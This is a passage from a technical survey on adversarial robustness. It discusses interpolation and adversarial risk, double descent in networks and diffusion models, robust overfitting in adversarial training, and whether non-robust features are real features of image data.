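Every estimator has at least this increase in error, but some have no more than that. Peng and Yang construct one by taking a good smooth estimator and changing its values only at the training inputs, moving each value just far enough to meet the tolerance. The resulting spikes have no width, but narrow continuous spikes, like those of Haas and colleagues' kernel, work as well if their width shrinks quickly enough as n grows.

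The integral is easy to estimate for small attacks. With 100 examples spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.001, about 20% of test inputs have a training input within ε. An exact fit therefore adds about 0.2σ² to the adversarial risk. If the fit can miss each training label by up to one noise standard deviation, this falls to 0.03σ², and with two standard deviations it falls to 0.002σ².

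Peng and Yang's results depend on how δ compares with the noise:

| Tolerance δ | Cost of fitting |
|---|---|
| at least a sufficiently large multiple of √log n | none in the rate |
| between a constant and (log n)^t, with t < 1/2 | once ε reaches n^{−1/D}, the risk falls more slowly than any power of n |
| at most a constant multiple of σ | about nεᴰ for small attacks; no convergence once ε is of order n^{−1/D}; growth like log(nεᴰ) for larger attacks |

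The first row is less encouraging than it looks. The largest of n normal noise values is about σ√(2 log n), or up to 3.7σ for 1,000 examples. A fit that may miss labels by that much hardly has to fit them, and the true function would usually be within that tolerance.

In the last row, interpolation starts to worsen the rate at very small attack radii. With D = 1, α = 1 and 1,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the best unrestricted estimator keeps its standard rate for attacks up to a radius of about 0.1, while the best interpolating estimator keeps it only up to about 0.00001.

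At a fixed radius, more data can increase an interpolator's adversarial risk, because more training inputs fall within the attacker's reach and the largest noise value among them grows. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". Once nεᴰ is large enough, always predicting zero is better than interpolating, because the true function is bounded while the interpolator's risk grows without limit. If an estimator does not have to fit the labels exactly, its risk never gets worse in rate as n grows.

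Wu and colleagues' bound, n^{1/D}, also grows with the sample size. They suggest discarding some training data or adding artificial coordinates that spread the inputs out. Peng and Yang's result points to the simpler remedy of keeping the data and not fitting the noise.

### Smooth fits and spiky fits in simulation

Peng and Yang tested the theory with one input, drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, and noise of variance 0.5. Their first test function is x³ − x. The baseline is local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the examples near each point and does not interpolate. Two variants move its values at the training inputs closer to the labels, one to within 0.91 and the other to within 0.3. The singular-kernel method also fits local polynomials, but its weights become infinite at zero distance, so the curve passes through every label. In theory, its standard risk converges at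 the best possible rate. Of the other two methods, one copies the label of the nearest example and the other finds the ReLU network with the smallest weights that fits all the data.

These are the median losses over 100 repetitions with n = 80.

| Method | Tolerance | Loss, ε = 0 | Loss, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial with spikes | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
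| Local polynomial with spikes | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows give the cleanest comparison because their curves differ only at the 80 training inputs. They have the same loss without an attack, but the spikes alone raise the loss under attack from 0.158 to 0.489. On average, two training inputs lie within the attacker's reach. The true function would have a loss of about 0.05 under this attack, because its value changes within the radius but the loss is still measured against its value at the original input. The network's results varied widely between repetitions, so its last figure is only a rough guide.

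Peng and Yang increased n from 80 to 300 for the second test function, x + cos(3x), with ε = 0.1. The loss of the local polynomial fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the loss of the singular-kernel fit rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel economy, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the standard error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest after about 20 passes and the standard error after about 30, so minimizing the error under attack required stopping earlier.

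The attack did less additional damage with all seven predictors. Peng and Yang connect this to their theory, in which training inputs are harder to reach in higher dimensions. But the added predictors also carried information about fuel economy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

### Whether the two results conflict

The law of robustness allows a smooth exact fit with enough parameters, whereas Peng and Yang show that no exact fit is robust, whatever the number of parameters, once ε reaches n^{−1/D}. The two results are compatible because they describe different relations between n and D.

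In high dimensions, the training inputs in a sample of realistic size are so far apart that a small attack almost never reaches one. The integral in Peng and Yang's rate is then negligible, and a function has enough room between inputs to fit each noisy label while changing only gradually, as Shmalo's network does.

If D is fixed and n keeps growing, the samples crowd together. Wu and colleagues' bound implies that L is then at least of order n^{1/D}, so an attack of radius n^{−1/D} may be able to move a prediction by as much as the noise. The risk that Peng and Yang study stops converging at the same radius. They also prove that attackers find steep places near typical inputs, whereas a bound on L shows only that such places exist somewhere in the cube.

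In double descent, extra parameters can therefore lower an interpolating model's adversarial risk only to the level set by the integral. They may narrow the spikes or make the function between them more accurate, but an attacker can still reach the training points with noisy labels.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law with robust generalisation, the question of whether a low error on attacked training inputs carries over to new ones. If a function with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of σ² − η, its training error under attack is at most (√(σ² − η) + εL)². Its adversarial risk on new noisy labels is at least σ². The difference between the two is therefore at least

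$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+\varepsilon L\big)^2 .$$

For an exact fit with σ² = 0.25 and εL = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.01, while the adversarial risk is at least 0.25. So a smooth exact fit can look almost perfectly robust on its own training data. This gap does not show that the fit is less robust than the true function, because the true function's adversarial risk is also at least σ².

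More and colleagues then ask how large L must be to allow such a gap. Over all bounded Lipschitz functions, their lower bound is again of order n^{1/D}. For functions with a limited adversarial loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius ε. As n grows with ε fixed, this bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − η))/ε, which is about σ/ε for a nearly exact fit. At that value, an attack could move a prediction by one noise standard deviation, which agrees with Peng and Yang.

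More and colleagues interpret the dependence on ε as an effect visible only at the local scale. A simpler explanation is that their local bound is weaker, since Wu and colleagues' bound applies to the same functions and keeps growing with n. More and colleagues also note that such arguments depend on the number of parameters only under a further assumption, such as isoperimetry.

### How much this implies for deep networks

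Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks that interpolate are fundamentally incapable of robustness. The theorem applies to networks in their setting, whatever the architecture or training method, if the squared training errors add up to no more than a constant times σ², which is a very close fit. Networks trained with early stopping or a strong penalty may not meet this condition.

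The theorem is stated for the least favourable true function in the class, but the argument about spikes uses only the label noise, so it works for other smooth functions too. The dependence on noise is a more serious restriction. With clean labels the integral vanishes, so the theorem does not explain the harm that Donhauser and colleagues found without noise. Many image datasets also have few wrong labels, and an attacker would need one close enough to the input to reach.

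The assumption about the inputs is just as restrictive. A density bounded away from zero means the data fill the whole cube, but photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The theorem therefore does not apply if photographs lie near a surface of much lower dimension, or if they form well-separated groups with consistent labels. In the first case, training inputs may be closer together than they would be if they filled the cube, and the attack could work at smaller radii than n^{−1/D}. In the second, a network may fit all the training inputs without any spikes.

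## Experiments with neural networks

In linear regression, the model can first fit the training data exactly at p = n. A network that also trains its first layer has no such simple threshold, because the number of examples it can fit depends on its design, the labels and how long it is trained. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expected the test error to peak where that number is close to n.

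### Peaks over width, training time and sample size

They tested this on 18-layer residual networks (ResNet18) and five-layer convolutional networks that classified images, and on six-layer transformers that translated between languages. They varied the width of each network and trained some of the classifiers for 4,000 passes through the data. In some runs, they also replaced 5% to 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones.

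Near the threshold, the test error levelled off with the original CIFAR-10 labels and peaked when label noise was added. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in translation, it peaked even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as one way to make labels hard for a model to represent. The solvable models support this view, since omitted features disturb a linear fit in the same way as noise. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as label noise, more examples or random cropping of the images, moved the peak to larger networks.

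The peak also appeared over training time. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose. For small networks, it fell throughout training.

More data sometimes made predictions worse. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, because the larger dataset raised the interpolation threshold to those sizes. The same happens in random-feature regression when an analyst pools two datasets of n samples each and the model has p = 2n features.

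A majority vote among five ResNets reduced the error most near the threshold, as Adlam and Pennington's formulas predict. But each network had its own random label noise, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the initial weights.

Nakkiran and colleagues adversarially trained ResNets of different widths against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5 and 1.0, using 25,000 CIFAR-10 images without added label noise. As width increased, the robust test error (the share of test images misclassified under attack) peaked prominently and then fell. Robust error in trained networks can therefore show a second descent, at least when the width grows and the number of pixels stays the same.

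### Why large models rarely show the peak

Most of these peaks disappeared when training stopped at the best moment, much as a tuned ridge penalty removes the peak in linear regression. On CIFAR-100, however, ResNets trained on the original labels still showed double descent as width increased.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and vision transformers improve with size. It suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that larger networks had lower test error, but that error did not always peak at the interpolation threshold. Label noise made the peak stronger and moved it to larger networks.

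The benefit of size past the threshold therefore appears in more settings than the peak does. Wilson connects this benefit with "effective dimensionality", roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. In a ResNet, effective dimensionality closely tracked the second descent, so it behaves somewhat like the shrinking coefficient vector in minimum-norm regression.

### A second descent that ends too high

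In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, a second descent need not lead to a good model. These models are trained by regression, in which a network takes an image with added noise and predicts the noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) paired each of n face photographs with m fixed draws of noise to make nm training pairs. They trained convolutional networks called U-Nets, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, and solved a random-feature model of the same task.

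The peak occurred at a much larger model size than in ordinary regression. In the random-feature model it is at p = nm. Each feature has one coefficient for each of the D pixels, so at the peak the model has nmD coefficients, the same as the number of noise values in the training set. The U-Nets also peaked at roughly nmD parameters, which is about 17 million for 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels and m = 8.

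Past the peak, the test loss fell again but levelled off above its first minimum. The variance fell, as it does in regression, but the bias ended up higher than before the peak. The bias is higher because the m noisy copies of each training image form a cluster around it. The function that best removes the noise from these copies moves each one back towards its training image, so a large network that approximates this function well learns to reproduce its training set. Adding parameters cannot remove this bias, because it comes from the training objective. With m = 1 there are no clusters, and in the random-feature model the second descent ends below the first minimum.

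Diffusion models are usually trained with fresh noise added to each image on every pass, so m, the number of noise samples per image, is often in the thousands, and the peak in test loss occurs at very large model sizes. Without regularisation, the test loss then rises once the model is large enough. With the best ridge penalty in the random-feature model, or early stopping in the U-Nets, the loss fell steadily as the model grew. A separate measure of image quality still showed double descent in the early-stopped U-Nets, which Urfin and colleagues think would disappear if that measure were used to decide when to stop training. Their experiments used a single dataset and no adversarial attacks.

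### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that image classifiers can get worse as adversarial training continues, whereas with ordinary training they usually keep improving or at least get no worse. They attacked each image with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps that increase the network's loss and keeps the total change within the allowed radius. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

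The robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which came after 100 passes through the data. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets and under ℓ2 attacks. The table gives the robust test error in per cent at its lowest point and at the end of training.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, lowest | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, lowest | ℓ2, final |
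|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

Early stopping recovers almost all of the lost robustness. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the ResNet18 checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. Early stopping also cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a refinement of adversarial training, had achieved a robust error of 43.4%, which rose to 50.6% if training continued to the end. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack.

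Other remedies left the robust error higher at the end of training: 55.2% with the best ℓ2 penalty on the weights, 53.0% with the best ℓ1 penalty and 48.8% with cutout, which hides a random patch of each image. A penalty strong enough to prevent the overfitting also made the networks too simple. In the noise-free regression of Donhauser and colleagues, by contrast, a ridge penalty and early stopping both help, and for the same geometric reason.

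Longer training and extra width had opposite effects on robustness. When Rice and colleagues varied the width of a residual network, the robust error at the end of training showed double descent. The lowest robust error reached during training also kept falling as the network grew wider. But at every width, the network was less robust at the end of training than it had been earlier. They concluded that robust overfitting and double descent are separate phenomena.

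### Label noise created by the attack

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, questioned that conclusion by training for much longer. After about 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10, the robust test error of a fairly large network began to fall again. A medium-sized network's error followed only the U-shaped curve, and a small network's error fell throughout. Ordinary training with noisy labels produces the same pattern across network sizes. Robust overfitting may therefore be the early part of double descent over training time, though it would still be distinct from double descent over width.

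These experiments used the original labels, so the label noise would have to come from the attack. Dong and colleagues argue that an attack can make an image more ambiguous while training still treats its original label as certain. For example, if every attacked training image has a 10% chance of belonging to a class other than its original one, keeping the original labels is equivalent to about 10% label noise. The definition of adversarial risk in regression also keeps the original label.

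They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Its leading term is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{h}{L},$$

where q is the average probability of the assigned class given the original image, L is how steeply that probability can change with the input, and h is its smallest curvature. The noise should therefore increase with the attack radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original image is unambiguous, q equals 1 and the bound implies no noise at all, so it is weak for datasets with mostly clear labels.

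The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues attacked a set of images once, then trained a network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. The network overfitted strongly when the attack radius was large, whereas an identical network trained on the original images did not. Much larger random noise did not cause overfitting either, which suggests that the direction of the changes matters.

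The remedy replaces each label with a mixture of the original label and the softened predictions of an adversarially trained network. The table shows how this affects the accuracy of a ResNet18 under attack.

| Dataset | Old labels, best | Old labels, final | New labels, best | New labels, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
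| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The improvement would be expected if the old labels were noisy, but it does not prove that they were, because softened labels also act as a regulariser. Label noise is also unlikely to explain all of the overfitting, since the linear classifiers of Donhauser and colleagues overfitted even when the training attacks could not change the true class.

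### Bias and variance as the attack grows

After adversarial training, bias makes up more of the error under attack than variance does. In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues found that the same is true on unaltered test images. If attacks create label noise, one might instead expect most of the error to be variance. They estimated bias and variance by training networks on separate halves of the training data, with attack radii of up to 20/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 16/255 on both CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

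The bias rose steadily with the attack radius, while the variance rose and then fell. The variance peaked close to the radius at which the network could no longer fit all the attacked training images, which Yu and colleagues took to be where the robust training error exceeded 2%. They see this as double descent in reverse, because strengthening the attack makes the training set harder to fit, as narrowing the network does.

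The theory of adversarially trained linear regression only partly matches this. Its peak also moves with the radius, but at a fixed p, a larger radius does not have to raise the variance first. With ‖β‖² = σ² = 1 and p = 1.1n, increasing the radius from 0 to 0.1 lowers the standard risk from about 11.1 to 7.7, even though the peak at a radius of 0.1 is at p = 1.1n.

Linear classification matches the neural network results better than linear regression does. When Yu and colleagues adversarially trained a logistic regression on 100 examples with 100 features, the variance rose and then fell as the radius grew, peaking at the threshold. Linear regression probably behaves differently because a small radius leaves its minimum-norm fit unchanged, whereas a classifier can keep fitting the attacked examples by changing its boundary.

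The effect of the perturbation radius on variance also depends on the dimension of the data. A popular explanation for the poor performance of adversarially trained networks is that their decision boundary becomes jagged as it weaves between small boxes around the training points. When a network was trained on such a problem in two dimensions, its variance only increased with the radius. In ten or more dimensions, the variance rose and then fell.

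The April 2026 theory by Zhang and colleagues suggests one way a larger attack could raise the bias. They study a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses "attention" to weight each patch. In their data, one patch contains a class signal of length ‖μ‖ and the others contain only noise. When the attack radius is small, the network learns to give the signal patch more weight. When the radius is closer to ‖μ‖, the attack prevents this learning, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Yu and colleagues measured convolutional networks without attention, so this mechanism cannot directly explain their results.

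### Are larger networks more robust?

Wider networks did better under attack in experiments by Rice and colleagues, but measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest that the gains are limited. Yu and colleagues trained residual networks at a radius of 8/255, with widths from 1 to 20 times a base size. The variance fell with width, but the bias hardly improved beyond a certain point. In the random-feature model without attacks, the variance also falls past the threshold while the bias stays flat.

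These results do not show the reversal that Hassani and Javanmard calculated, in which enough extra width makes an adversarially trained random-feature model less robust, but they do not rule it out for wider networks. Wider networks made fewer errors under attack, but this may be because they were better classifiers in general. Neither experiment tested this by comparing networks of different sizes with equal standard accuracy.

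The transformer theory does not predict an advantage for size either. After simplification, its upper bound on the robust test error is

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon)^2}{s^2}\right),$$

where ε is the attack radius for each patch, s² is the noise variance in each coordinate and C is a constant. The width of the network does not appear, although the theorem requires it to be large. Width does affect the radius at which attention stops learning, which is of order ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, so a wider layer may lose the use of attention at a slightly smaller radius.

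Adding data had a clearer benefit than adding width. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the best robust error on CIFAR-10 from 46.7% to 40.2%. Yu and colleagues decomposed the error and found that additional unlabelled data reduced both bias and variance, while starting from an adversarially pretrained network mainly reduced bias. Early stopping reduced variance but slightly raised bias. A larger training set can make a minimum-norm regression fit less robust by lengthening its coefficient vector, but these networks were trained on attacked images, which penalises sensitivity to attack.

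### Predictive but fragile features

The weak-feature regression example is vulnerable because an ℓ∞ attack can change many useful inputs at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers are vulnerable for a similar reason. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a class label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the perturbation Δ for each input to make y·f(x + Δ) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is "non-robust".

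To show that such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. For the robust set, they took a target image from the original training set and a randomly chosen starting image. They changed the starting image until it produced the same response as the target in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave it the target's label. The resulting image should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good standard accuracy and some robustness. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to create the images, training on them gave good standard accuracy but almost no robustness.

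"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a dataset built from adversarial examples. The researchers altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled images classified ordinary test images well. The alterations must therefore have contained information that also predicts the class of unaltered images.

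How much information they contained is disputed. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one such experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit one classifier's errors and do not reflect any property of the data. Such examples can coexist with ones that do, and Ilyas and colleagues had noted that vulnerability might also have other causes.

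*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. These features were of little use to networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts, so Li and colleagues call them shortcuts that work for one way of training. Networks trained without labels on robust features were still largely vulnerable to attack.

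Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often attacks exploit non-robust features of the data and how often they exploit "bugs" in the attacked network. They trained four more networks with the same design and data but different initial weights. They counted an attack as using features if it also changed the average prediction of these four networks, and as using a bug if it did not. On CIFAR-10, many successful attacks with a small radius used bugs, while most with a larger radius used non-robust features. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small radii and increased the radius attackers needed to manipulate features.

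The bugs, adversarial examples designed not to affect other networks, were also easy to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images, about 86% of the bugs went back to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time.

The minimum-norm fit has similar weaknesses. With forty examples and a hundred features, its squared norm is 0.43, of which only 0.16 comes from the part shared by fits to different training sets. The rest is random error, which averaging reduces. The four networks, by contrast, all share one training set, so they may also share errors that come from its particular examples, which the four-network test would count as features of the data.

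Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the robust dataset. Ordinary training on it gave an accuracy of only 2.0% against attacks of radius 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. Filtering the images this way therefore preserves only a small part of the benefit of adversarial training. The researchers attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the robust dataset.

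Non-robust features resemble weak features most closely under ℓ∞ attacks. In a version of the weak-feature example with 100 features and labels of ±1, each feature averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. An attack that can change every feature by more than 0.1 can reverse each feature's average relation to the label, so every feature is useful but non-robust.

Weak and non-robust features are still different. A feature is weak if it carries a small share of the signal, and non-robust if the attack is large compared with the feature's difference between classes. A single feature that carries the whole signal can therefore be non-robust if its values are small enough, and many weak features can be robust if each varies widely compared with the attack, as in the latent-space model in its original units. The image experiments show that networks use fragile patterns, but not whether each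 pattern is weak.
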